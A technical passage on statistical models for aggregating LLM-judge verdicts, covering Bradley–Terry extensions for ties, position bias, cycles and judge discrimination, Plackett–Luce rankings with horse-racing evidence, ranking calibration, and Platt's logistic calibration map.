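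The new parameter $\nu$ controls how common ties are, and setting $\nu=0$ recovers the basic model. In the example, a gap of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) and $\nu = 1.41$ reproduce the 40%, 20% and 40%. Ties become rarer as the gap grows. With the same $\nu$, two equal answers tie 41% of the time, compared with 31% for a gap of 2 and 16% for a gap of 4.

Davidson's fit still matches each item's wins plus half its ties. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, it therefore ranks the items exactly as the half-win method does and improves only the probabilities.

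A single $\nu$ is restrictive because any two pairs with the same gap must tie equally often. Ameli and colleagues fitted the model and the older Rao–Kupper model to human votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, and both had errors above 10% on ties. In the Rao–Kupper model, a tie occurs when the perceived difference falls below a threshold. Giving each system its own tie parameters reduced the error about a hundredfold, though part of that improvement is automatic because extra parameters cannot worsen the fit to the same data.

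### From repeated votes to a probability

Dadkhahi and colleagues use Davidson's formula for a different purpose. They ask a judge about one pair several times, half the time in each order, and convert the votes into probabilities for the human label (A better, B better or tie). Write $c_A$, $c_B$ and $c_0$ for the votes for A, for B and for a tie, and $n$ for the total. Two features summarise the votes:

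$$s = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{c_A+1}{c_B+1}, \qquad t = \ln\frac{c_0+1}{n+1}$$

The feature $s$ measures how lopsided the decisive votes are, and $t$ measures how common ties are. Adding 1 to each count keeps the features finite when the votes are unanimous. The probabilities are proportional to $e^{\beta s}$ for A, $e^{-\beta s}$ for B and $e^{\eta_0+\eta_1 t}$ for a tie.

The three parameters, $\beta$, $\eta_0$ and $\eta_1$, are fitted to a calibration set with human labels by minimising the ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for ordered outcomes. The score treats a tie as lying between the two wins, so if A is better, the penalty is 2 for putting all the probability on B and 1 for putting it all on a tie.

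The final decision minimises the expected error on the same scale, where naming the wrong winner counts as 2 and confusing a tie with a win counts as 1. This means naming an answer the winner if its probability of winning is above one half, and otherwise declaring a tie.

Suppose the fit gave $\beta=1.5$, $\eta_0=1$ and $\eta_1=0.5$. Seven votes for A, three for B and two ties produce probabilities of 0.47 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.36 for a tie, so the decision is a tie. With nine votes for A, one for B and two ties, A's probability is 0.68 and the decision is A. A majority vote would pick A in both cases.

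The table gives some of the average errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

| Task | Majority, 4 votes | Majority, 12 votes | Calibrated, 4 votes | Calibrated, 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.506 | 0.497 |
| Factuality | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.487 | 0.451 |
| Mathematics | 0.360 | 0.384 | 0.306 | 0.285 |
| Safety | 0.373 | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.285 |

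The last three tasks come from RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. On all six tasks, majority voting got worse with more votes and the calibrated method got better. On the Chinese–English translations, the calibrated judge with 12 votes predicted the consensus of the other raters better than seven of the eight individual raters did.

The calibrated method has an advantage over a majority vote because it learns from labels. But the labels alone don't explain the gain, since putting the same labelled examples into the judge's prompt worked much less well on the instruction-following task. On two representative tasks, 20 labels were enough to beat majority voting, and the benefit levelled off after 60 to 80.

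However, parameters fitted on the translation tasks usually transferred poorly to RewardBench 2, and vice versa. One reason may be that "tie" means different things in the two settings. In RewardBench 2, two answers tie if both are acceptable or both are unacceptable, however much they differ in quality. Tie rates also change with the prompt, so a developer who rewords the prompt should refit the parameters. These results measure the quality of decisions, so they don't directly show that outcomes given a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time.

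### Answer order

Position bias is a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model adds an order term $b$ to the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \begin{cases}\theta_i-\theta_j+b & \text{if } i \text{ comes first}\\ \theta_i-\theta_j-b & \text{if } j \text{ comes first}\end{cases}$$

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, estimated this term for 15 judges on sets of 30 short factual answers. It was 1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8, based on a single set, and 0.95 for GPT-5.1. These judges would pick the first of two equally strong answers 80% and 72% of the time, respectively. DeepSeek-chat had the opposite bias, at −2.40, and would pick the first answer only 8% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-pro had almost no bias.

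A bias of this size can decide close comparisons but have little effect on lopsided ones. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1 both identified all five best answers in every set they judged.

The standard remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders and average the results. Qian and colleagues do this with the judge's probabilities before fitting any strengths. Averaging preserves the direction of the preference, but it pulls the probability towards one half. Suppose A's true strength exceeds B's by 1, which gives A a win probability of 0.73, and the order term is 1.36. The judge gives A a 0.91 chance when A comes first and 0.41 when it comes second. The average is 0.66, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.67.

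The shrinkage is also uneven. A gap of 1 loses a third of its size and a gap of 4 loses 18%. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that for almost any set of strengths, averaged probabilities can't follow the Bradley–Terry pattern exactly once the comparisons include three items that are all compared with each other. Averaging the two log-odds avoids this problem because the $b$ terms cancel, which leaves the gap of 1 unchanged.

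The 0.66 average is better for forecasting the judge's next verdict when the order is chosen at random, and the 0.73 average is better for estimating the judge's preference without the position bias.

Plain verdicts have no log-odds to average, so the analyst has to estimate $b$ together with the strengths. This works only if the order isn't tied to the items. Suppose a developer compares new systems only with baseline systems and always puts the new one first. Adding $b$ to every new system's strength would fit the verdicts exactly as well as a preference for the first answer, and more data of the same kind would not separate the two. As long as the comparisons connect all the items, showing even one pair in both orders makes $b$ identifiable in principle, though estimating it precisely takes more data.

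DIAL builds on this model to predict human preferences from a panel of judges. It first estimates each judge's strengths and order term, then extracts a consensus, a single set of strengths that the judges share to varying degrees. In its simplest form, DIAL assumes that people's strengths are the consensus multiplied by a constant, so a small number of human comparisons can be enough to estimate that constant. If the judges' data are poor, a tunable weight lets the human comparisons change the consensus as well.

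In simulations with 20,000 judge comparisons, DIAL's typical error in the order terms was 0.039, compared with 0.68 for methods that assumed no order effect. Cai and colleagues then collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three sets of human preferences. For five judges that were especially sensitive to order, they removed 95% of the comparisons in one of the two orders. A pooled fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting held-out human votes, while DIAL stayed stable.

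With all 21 judges, DIAL also ranked the 20 Chatbot Arena systems well using few human votes. A Bradley–Terry fit to human votes alone needed 800 votes before its estimates were finite in every trial. Most of DIAL's advantage there seems to come from the judges' consensus, because another method that calibrated the same consensus with isotonic regression came within 0.013 of DIAL's Kendall correlation.

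One constant doesn't suit every population, though. On the 828 non-English Chatbot Arena prompts, a statistical test rejected, in every usable trial, the assumption that people's strengths were a multiple of the overall consensus. After Cai and colleagues refitted the consensus on non-English prompts, the test never rejected that assumption.

### Cycles

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The first two preferences require $\theta_A > \theta_B > \theta_C$, and the third requires $\theta_C > \theta_A$. No set of strengths satisfies both. Put another way, the gaps around any loop have to cancel:

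$$(\theta_A-\theta_B)+(\theta_B-\theta_C)+(\theta_C-\theta_A)=0$$

If the judge makes each of these choices eight times out of ten, the observed log-odds are 1.39 each and add up to 4.16. Every answer has ten wins and ten losses, so the best fit gives all three the same strength and predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair, even though the judge clearly prefers one answer in each.

Even a careful judge can produce this cycle. For example, it might compare answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefer whichever is better on at least two of the three. If the order from best to worst is A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity, and C, A, B on brevity, the judge will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

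Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for cycles using prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline. They had every pair of answers judged in both orders and averaged the results. For each trio of systems, they calculated the share of prompts on which no ranking of the three fit the verdicts.

| Systems compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
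|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo was therefore only slightly better than chance at avoiding them. Position bias affected at least one of the three comparisons on over 96% of its prompts. But position bias doesn't explain every cycle, because GPT-4-Turbo produced some even when all three of its verdicts stayed the same after the answers were swapped.

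A softer measure compares each observed win probability with the one that the other two pairs imply under Bradley–Terry. As the systems became more similar, the average discrepancy (a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two agree) rose from 0.112 to 0.143 for GPT-4-Turbo and stayed at about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both judges are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. The difference between them suggests that stronger judges produce fewer cycles, but two judges are too few to show a trend reliably.

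Some remedies for position bias don't help with cycles. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but increased the number of cycles. Averaging over both answer orders instead of choosing one at random cut GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44% but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

Most cycles disappeared when Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged over prompts. Among 20 systems judged by GPT-4-Turbo, they found no cycles in the overall win rates, but these rates still weren't quite consistent with each other. One system had a 50% win rate against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The first system should therefore also have beaten Claude 68% of the time. It won 72%, which makes the gap in log-odds 25% larger than predicted.

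Discrepancies like this are enough to change the ranks on a leaderboard that compares every system with one baseline. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues used each of the 20 systems as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the systems kept the same rank throughout. They then compared every system with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.82 to 0.86. This is a sensible way to get a ranking because no single opponent has too much influence.

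The strengths still cannot represent a cycle, however. For a pair that belongs to a cycle, the observed share of verdicts estimates the probability better than the gap between the fitted strengths does, provided the pair has enough verdicts.

### Unequal judges

Judges also differ in how well they tell good answers from bad ones, and fitting one set of strengths to all their verdicts ignores this. Qian and colleagues show that fitting the soft Bradley–Terry model to a panel is the same as fitting it to the panel's average probabilities, so a judge that guesses has as much weight as one that discriminates well.

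The usual extension gives each judge $k$ a discrimination parameter $a_k$:

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\bigl(a_k(\theta_i-\theta_j)\bigr)$$

When two items' strengths differ by 1, a judge with $a_k=2$ picks the stronger item 88% of the time, and a judge with $a_k=0.5$ does so 62% of the time. A judge with $a_k=0$ guesses at random. The fit estimates the strengths and the discrimination parameters together, without human labels. Qian and colleagues use the judges' probabilities and call their version BT-σ, where $\sigma_k$ is $1/a_k$. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses plain verdicts.

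In simulations by Xu, Tan and colleagues, the 95% confidence intervals from the ordinary model, which treats all judges equally, contained the true strengths less than 95% of the time. Coverage fell further with more data, because ignoring the differences between judges biases the estimates and additional verdicts only narrow the intervals around the wrong values. With the model that includes discrimination parameters, coverage stayed close to 95%.

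On Chatbot Arena data with ten AI judges, the extension raised the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but its lead over Claude-v1 was 0.003, far too small to distinguish the two models.

Qian and colleagues found smaller gains with eight small open judges. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, replacing the soft fit with BT-σ raised the average correlation with the human ranking from 0.494 to 0.505. Correcting each judge's probabilities with temperatures fitted to human labels gave 0.502.

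These are all tests of rankings, and the extension makes the probabilities harder to interpret. Multiplying every $a_k$ by 2 and halving every strength changes none of the predictions, so the analyst has to choose a scale. Xu, Tan and colleagues set the product of the $a_k$ to 1. A gap of 1 in strength then means a 73% win probability for a hypothetical judge with $a_k=1$, and how sharp that judge is depends on which judges are on the panel.

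Suppose four judges all have $a_k=1$ and A leads B by 1. If the developer adds a fifth judge that guesses almost at random, with $a_k=0.03$, rescaling to bring the product of the $a_k$ values back to 1 halves every gap. The imaginary judge's probability of picking A falls from 0.73 to 0.62, yet the four original judges still pick A 73% of the time. A developer who wants a real judge's probability should therefore use that judge's own $a_k$. Predicting people's preferences requires a value for people, such as DIAL's constant, and estimating that value takes human comparisons.

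The arbitrary scale also affects comparisons of precision. Xu, Tan and colleagues report that their intervals on Chatbot Arena were narrower on average than the ordinary model's (0.264 compared with 0.278). But their estimated strengths covered a narrower range (1.31 compared with 1.93), so their intervals were wider relative to that range.

### Biases that judges share

Discrimination parameters give more weight to consistent judges, but a judge can be consistent without being right. In Qian and colleagues' SummEval experiments, $1/\sigma_k$ correlated at 0.90 with how rarely a judge's verdicts formed cycles and at 0.72 with how well the judge agreed with people. In tests by Xu, Zeng and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B based its verdicts almost entirely on how elaborate the answers were and identified 12% of the best answers, compared with 17% for random picking.

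One such judge in a good panel does limited damage, because the strengths implied by its rankings won't match those implied by the others'. If most of the panel shares the bias, the fit will treat the biased ordering as the truth and the unbiased judges as noisy. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without outside information, nobody can tell a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority.

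The algebra shows why. Let $x_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and let $c_k$ be the bonus that judge $k$ gives for elaboration. Leaving out discrimination and order, the judge's log-odds are

$$\theta_i-\theta_j+c_k(x_i-x_j)$$

Adding 1 to the strength of every elaborate answer and subtracting 1 from every judge's $c_k$ leaves all the log-odds unchanged, so the verdicts fit both accounts equally well. If every judge picks an elaborate answer over a terse one 80% of the time, the elaborate answer may be better by 1.39, or the two may be equally good and all the judges may have a bias of 1.39. Comparing judges can reveal that one favours elaboration more than another, but not which of them, if any, gives it the weight it deserves.

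Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove this for a single judge and confirm it on real verdicts. In 48 sets of answers, changing the assumed bias and refitting the strengths left the likelihood exactly the same, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

Software can still output a "debiased" strength, but the number depends on an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to length or elaboration. In a test that Xu, Zeng and colleagues designed to make this assumption true, the correction helped five of the cheaper judges considerably. For example, the share of the best answers that Llama-3.1-8B found rose from 50% to 82%. On SummEval, where people rated longer summaries higher, the same kind of correction reduced the share of the best answers found from 52% to 43%.

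Trusted labels can show which case applies. Xu, Zeng and colleagues switch the correction on only if it agrees with a few trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected fit does. With ten or more labels, this test never switched on a harmful correction in 6,000 trials at each number of labels, but the trials reused 60 sets of answers, so a failure rate of up to 6% can't be ruled out. When the correction was appropriate, the test switched it on only 59% of the time, even with 40 labels.

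The other solution is to show the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. Both versions have the same quality by construction, so their strengths cancel and the verdict depends only on $c_k$ and the order term. This requires no human labels, but it works only for a bias the developer has thought of and can vary without changing the quality. If all the judges treat the same false claim as true, changing the answer's length won't reveal the error.

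## The Plackett–Luce model: probabilities from whole rankings

The Bradley–Terry model handles one pair at a time. A listwise judge returns the order of a whole list, and the Plackett–Luce model assigns a probability to that order. It treats the judge as picking the best item from the full list, then the best of the items left, and so on. At each step, an item's chance of being picked is its worth divided by the total worth of the items still available. An item's worth is its $\gamma$ from the Bradley–Terry model, the exponential of its strength. R. Duncan Luce published the choice rule in 1959, and Robin Plackett published the model for rankings in 1975.

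If we number the items in the order the judge ranked them, the probability of the ranking is

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ m) = \prod_{r=1}^{m-1} \frac{\gamma_r}{\gamma_r+\gamma_{r+1}+\dots+\gamma_m}$$

With two items, the product has a single factor, $\gamma_1/(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. For any two items in a longer list, the probability that one ranks above the other still follows this formula.

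The likelihood of several independent rankings is the product of their probabilities. Zermelo's fitting procedure, as generalised by Hunter, also fits this model. It replaces an item's wins with the number of rankings in which the item isn't last, and the sum runs over every choice in which the item was available. The likelihood can also include incomplete rankings. A judge that names only its top three out of ten items contributes the first three factors.

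Suppose answers A, B and C have worths of 4, 2 and 1. A comes top with probability 4/7, or 0.571. If it does, B beats C with probability 2/3, so the full order A, B, C has probability 0.381. That is the most likely of the six orders, yet the judge would return a different one more than 60% of the time. A can come second in two ways, behind B (2/7 × 4/5 = 0.229) or behind C (1/7 × 4/6 = 0.095), which gives 0.324 in total. The other places work the same way:

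| Answer | Worth | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.571 | 0.324 | 0.105 |
| B | 2 | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.286 |
| C | 1 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.610 |

### The same model as a race

The Gumbel-noise account of the Bradley–Terry model also applies to whole lists, where the judge sorts all the items by perceived strength. *A stochastic rank ordered logit model for rating multi-competitor games and sports* (Glickman and Hennessy, 2015) starts from this assumption about competitors' performances.

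Picturing a race makes it easier to see why this works. Each item's finishing time is drawn from an exponential distribution whose rate is the item's worth, so A takes a quarter as long as C on average. An item's chance of finishing first is then its share of the total worth. Exponential times are memoryless, so the time already elapsed doesn't affect how much longer an item will take. After the first item finishes, the contest for second place is therefore a new race among the rest, as in the repeated-choice account. Minus the logarithm of each item's time equals its strength plus Gumbel noise.

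Building a ranking from the worst item up can give different probabilities from building it from the best item down. Powell's *Generalizing the Elo rating system for multiplayer games and races* treats a contest as a series of rounds that each identify the worst competitor left. Suppose each round eliminates an item with probability proportional to 1 divided by its worth. With worths of 4, 2 and 1, every pair has the same win probability as when the best item is chosen first, but A comes top 61% of the time instead of 57%. Win probabilities for pairs therefore don't determine an item's chance of being best in a list, even when they are exactly right.

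### One ranking carries no distances

A developer who has just one ranking can't estimate the worths. Suppose the judge ranks A first, B second and C third, and we set the worths to $k^2$, $k$ and 1:

| Ratio $k$ between neighbours | Probability of the observed order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.381 |
| 10 | 0.819 |
| 100 | 0.980 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 |

With a single ranking, the likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as the worths spread apart, so there is no best fit. Ford's condition for a finite Bradley–Terry fit applies here too, with ranking above an item in some list counting as beating it. A single ranking always fails this condition because no item ranks above its top item. Ten rankings also fail it if A comes first in all of them.

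Some programs turn ranks into numbers by assuming the same gap in strength between each pair of neighbouring items. The resulting probabilities add up to one, but for a given ranking, the chosen gap size determines their values.

### Ways to get the distances

The most direct method is to ask the same judge repeatedly and let its inconsistency set the scale, as with pairs. A language model that writes out a ranking label by label makes one choice after another, so it fits the Plackett–Luce model's description of ranking unusually well. If its label probabilities follow the Plackett–Luce pattern at a sampling temperature of 1, a temperature of $T$ raises every worth to the power $1/T$. At 0.5, the worths 4, 2 and 1 become 16, 4 and 1, and A's chance of coming top rises from 0.57 to 0.76. But the pattern may not hold, because the judge's probabilities for second place may be quite different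 from those that the worths for first place imply.

Shuffling the input order produces variation even at a temperature of zero, because many judges are sensitive to position. The gaps then measure how consistently each preference holds when positions change. Suppose a deterministic judge gives a fixed bonus to whichever answer it reads first. Shuffling will reverse the ranking of A and B only if their gap is smaller than the bonus, so larger gaps still have no finite estimate. Shuffling is still worth doing because it stops position bias from favouring particular items, but the resulting scale partly measures that bias.

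With several judges, the gaps describe agreement within the panel, and the results can be odd when the panel is split. Suppose one judge ranks the answers A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The best Plackett–Luce fit gives B a worth of 1 and the others 0.707 each. Because B never came last, it gets the highest chance of coming top, 41%, although neither judge put it first. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same judges' pairwise preferences would make all three answers equal.

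As with pairs, a prior keeps the gaps between strengths finite. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) recommends one for its stability, and *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with a gamma distribution for each worth. With only one ranking, though, the prior determines the size of the gaps. Suppose the developer assumes that the strengths follow a normal distribution around zero and picks the most probable values after seeing the order A, B, C. A's chance of beating B is then 0.61 if the standard deviation is 1 and 0.84 if it is 3, even though the judge's ranking is the same.

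### Splitting a ranking into pairs

A ranking of ten answers contains 45 pairs, which a developer can enter into a Bradley–Terry program as 45 separate verdicts. Statisticians call this rank breaking. If the Plackett–Luce model holds and the developer keeps every pair, the estimated strengths approach the right values as the number of rankings grows. They do not if the developer keeps only neighbouring pairs. For example, if answers A, B and C have worths of 4, 2 and 1, A beats C 80% of the time overall but only 73% of the time when the two are next to each other.

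Keeping all the pairs makes the confidence intervals too narrow, because the program treats the pairs as independent. Once the judge has put A above B and B above C, the order of A and C is settled and gives no further evidence. For $m$ equally strong items and many independent rankings, the true variance of an estimated gap is $(m+1)/3$ times the variance that the program reports. With ten items that is 3.7 times, so the intervals should be almost twice as wide, and with twenty items they should be 2.6 times as wide. A developer can avoid the error by fitting the Plackett–Luce model directly if its assumptions are reasonable, or otherwise by bootstrapping whole rankings instead of single pairs.

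Rank breaking harms the order much less. Grishina and colleagues compared 14 recommendation algorithms on 89 datasets and fitted both models. The Bradley–Terry ranking had an average Kendall correlation of 0.567 with the rankings on individual datasets, and the Plackett–Luce ranking had 0.558.

The opposite mistake is to keep only the winner. For ten equally strong items, a full ranking carries about eight times as much information about the strengths as the winner alone. Bolton and Chapman (1986), in *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track*, used this extra information to get more precise estimates from 200 horse races. The gain is real only if the same worths apply to every place, which the horse-racing literature gives good reason to doubt.

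### Near-duplicate answers

In the Plackett–Luce model, the odds between two items don't depend on what else is in the list. If A is twice as likely as B to rank first among three answers, it is still twice as likely among thirty. This property, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, lets a developer fit worths on one list and use them on another.

It fails badly when some answers are nearly the same. Suppose we add lightly reworded copies of A, each with a worth of 4, to the list of A, B and C:

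| List | A or a copy comes top | B comes top | C comes top |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| One copy of A added | 0.727 | 0.182 | 0.091 |
| Nine copies of A added | 0.930 | 0.047 | 0.023 |

If the judge reacts to every version of A in the same way, B should still come top 28.6% of the time, but with nine copies the model gives it a probability of 4.7%.

The model assumes that the judge makes a separate error on each item, so each copy gives the same content another chance to be overrated. This assumption may hold if the errors come from the wording. But if the judge overrates A because it treats a false claim in A as true, it will make the same error on the copies. This matters because developers often use judges to choose among many samples from one model, which can be almost identical.

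A developer can test a judge by adding a reworded copy of one answer to some lists and checking how often the other answers still come first. If their share of first places doesn't change, the developer should group the duplicates and rank one answer from each group. If it drops as the table predicts, the model describes the judge correctly. Even then, adding copies of A doesn't change the probability that B has the best content.

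### Second and third places in horse races

Horse racing offers a much older test of whether one set of worths can explain every place. Bettors' money gives an estimate of each horse's chance of winning, and thousands of races show who came second and third. Harville (1973), in *Assigning Probabilities to the Outcomes of Multi-Entry Competitions*, derived the probability of every finishing order from the win probabilities alone. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that horse $i$ wins, then

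$$P(i \text{ first}, j \text{ second}) = \pi_i \cdot \frac{\pi_j}{1-\pi_i}$$

This is the Plackett–Luce model with the win probabilities as worths. If two horses have win probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, the chance that they finish first and second in that order is 0.4 × 0.3/0.6, or 0.2.

The formula inherits the assumption that exponential times have no memory, which isn't very plausible for horses. A strong horse that fails to win has probably had a bad run, and that should also count against it in the contest for second. Later models replaced the exponential times with normal ones (Henery's model) or gamma ones (Stern's), but both required awkward numerical integration. Lo and Bacon-Shone (1992), in *An Approximation to Ordering Probabilities of Multi-Entry Competitions*, found a simple substitute. They kept Harville's formula but raised the win probabilities to a power before each later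 choice:

$$P(i, j, k) = \pi_i \cdot \frac{\pi_j^{\lambda}}{\sum_{s\neq i}\pi_s^{\lambda}} \cdot \frac{\pi_k^{\tau}}{\sum_{t\neq i,j}\pi_t^{\tau}}$$

Setting both exponents to 1 recovers Harville's formula. To match the normal model, Lo and Bacon-Shone used $\lambda = 0.76$ and $\tau = 0.62$. These values shrink the log-odds gap between any two horses by 24% in the contest for second place and by 38% in the contest for third.

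The corrected formula predicted results better at both tracks tested. The last column of the table converts the improvement in log-likelihood into the geometric average increase in the probability given to the actual result.

| Track and event | Races | Gain in log-likelihood | Increase per race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meadowlands, first two in order | 510 | 16.5 | 3.3% |
| Hong Kong, first two in either order | 4,153 | 32.3 | 0.8% |
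| Meadowlands, first three in order | 120 | 11.8 | 10.4% |
| Hong Kong, first three in order | 1,809 | 80.2 | 4.5% |

So Harville's errors are real but not enormous, and they are larger for the first three places than for the first two. They are also systematic. Applying the 0.76 exponent to answers with worths of 4, 2 and 1 lowers A's chance of coming second from 0.324 to 0.302 and raises C's from 0.248 to 0.286. (This is only an illustration, because the exponent depends on the size of the field. In Hong Kong it averaged 0.67 for four horses and 0.79 for fourteen.)

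The size of the correction also varies between countries. In Japan, Harville's formula fit the data better than the normal model, with log-likelihoods of −8,978 and −8,987. A gamma model between the two fit best, at −8,950, and its matching exponents are about 0.88 and 0.81. Using the Hong Kong exponents in Japan would therefore have been slightly worse than making no correction.

Better probabilities don't always lead to better bets. In *The Application of Ranking Probability Models to Racetrack Betting* (1995), Lo, Bacon-Shone and Busche got higher long-term returns at some tracks by replacing the exponential assumption. But a smaller comparison by Hausch, Lo and Ziemba, on one type of bet, slightly favoured Harville's exponential model over the normal model.

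All of these tests start from given win probabilities, which can also be wrong. Lo and Bacon-Shone (2008), in *Probability and Statistical Models for Racing*, estimated the exponent that turns the share of money bet on each horse into its real chance of winning. It was between 1.10 and 1.16 at five American tracks, where favourites won more often than the betting implied, and 0.94 at Hong Kong's Sha Tin. Benter (1994), in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, estimated win probabilities for a Hong Kong betting syndicate by combining a statistical model of the horses with the public's odds.

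Lo and Bacon-Shone also tested whether horses' errors are independent. A correlation that is the same for every pair of horses has no effect on the finishing order, because a shared disturbance moves the whole field together. So they let pairs of stronger horses have higher correlations. On 400 eight-horse races in Hong Kong, this improved the fit only marginally (p = 0.06). Letting weaker horses be more erratic did equally well, and in their approximation the two explanations are equivalent. This is weak evidence of dependence between horses, and a poor guide to near-duplicate answers, which have far more in common than two horses do.

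The lesson for AI judges is to check each place separately. A developer with enough labelled lists can fit one exponent for first place, another for second and so on. We have no reason to expect the racetrack values to apply, or even the exponents to fall from each place to the next. An exponent near zero for the lower places would mean that the judge's worths are almost useless for predicting the order there.

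### What it means to calibrate a whole ranking

A model that gives a probability to every order can be calibrated in some respects and not in others. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) formally defines different kinds of calibration. The strictest, full-rank calibration, requires that among all cases where the model predicted the same distribution over complete orders, each order occurs as often as that distribution states. Rankwise calibration is weaker because it applies to one order at a time. Among all cases where the model gave the order A, B, C a probability of 0.2, that order must occur 20% of the time, even if the predictions for the other orders differ between cases. Errors in cases with different predictions for the other orders can therefore cancel out.

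Two further definitions apply to parts of a ranking. Sub-$k$ calibration concerns the relative order of any $k$ chosen items, so sub-2 calibration is about pairs. Top-$k$ calibration concerns which items fill the first $k$ places and their order. Thies and colleagues prove that full-rank calibration implies all the others, but in general neither sub-$k$ nor top-$k$ calibration implies the other.

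In one of their counterexamples, all six orders of A, B and C are equally likely. A model assigns probability 1/3 to the order ABC, 1/3 to CBA, and 1/12 to each of the other four. This gives the correct probability of 0.5 for every pair, but B's chance of coming top is only 1/6, when it should be 1/3. A different model assigns 1/3 each to ABC, BAC and CAB. This gives each answer the correct chance of coming top but gets every pair wrong, with a probability of 2/3 that A beats B, that A beats C, and that B beats C. A developer who needs the probability that an answer is the best in its list therefore has to test that probability directly, even if the pairwise probabilities have passed every test.

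Thies and colleagues then measured calibration on real preferences, including 170 survey respondents' rankings of six German political parties and 602 people's rankings of 15 films. The Plackett–Luce model was generally poorly calibrated. So was the Mallows model, in which orders become less likely the further they are from a central ranking. For pairs, the best calibrated method used a separate classifier for each pair of items. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because those classifiers got an extra calibration step and the Plackett–Luce model did not. But the good calibration disappeared when Thies and colleagues converted the classifiers' probabilities into Plackett–Luce worths, which forced all the pairs to fit one set of strengths.

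Calibration over complete orders is hard to measure. Fifteen films have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, and the data contained only 260 of them. When every order has a tiny probability, the expected calibration error is close to zero whether the model is good or bad. Thies and colleagues therefore suggest measuring calibration on pairs first, and on larger groups only if the pairwise error is acceptable. They consider an error above about 0.1 on pairs a clear sign that the model is also miscalibrated for longer rankings.

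Thies and colleagues also tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones. They used the Plackett–Luce formula to turn the four scores into a probability that each answer was correct. Better calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that quality is more gradual in the first two categories, while a small slip in a proof can make the whole answer wrong.

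The printed formula for this test divides each reward by the sum of the four rewards, which would be right if the rewards were worths. Reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry formula produce strengths, so the developer has to exponentiate the rewards before dividing. Rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the top answer a probability of 0.61 with exponentiation and 0.67 without it. If the developer adds 10 to all four rewards, the correct calculation still gives 0.61, but the printed formula gives 0.28. The printed formula may be shorthand, but anyone who applies it literally will get probabilities that depend on the arbitrary level of the rewards.

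## Calibration maps: logistic and isotonic regression

A calibration map turns a judge's score into a probability that humans prefer an answer or that the answer is correct, which fitted strengths alone can't provide. To build one, a developer collects a calibration set of items that have both a judge score and a reference label, and fits a function from score to probability. The developer then applies the function to new items that have only a score. The score can be a grade, a reward, the margin between two answers or the judge's stated probability.

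Most calibration maps never assign a lower probability to a higher score. They differ in how many shapes they can take, and therefore in how many labels it takes to fit them.

### Platt's logistic map

John Platt published the standard map in 1999. He wanted probabilities from support vector machines, a type of classifier whose scores have no natural scale. For a score $s$, the map is

$$P(Y=1 \mid s) = \sigma(as+b)$$

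The slope $a$ sets how quickly the probability rises, and the probability passes one half at $s=-b/a$. The developer chooses the $a$ and $b$ that give the lowest log loss on the calibration set.

The formula is exactly right in one simple case. Suppose half of the answers are correct. Correct answers score 8 on average and wrong ones score 6, and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with a variance of 2.5. Write $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the two averages, $v$ for the variance and $\pi$ for the share of correct answers. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an answer with score $s$ is correct are

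$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \frac{(s-\mu_0)^2-(s-\mu_1)^2}{2v}$$

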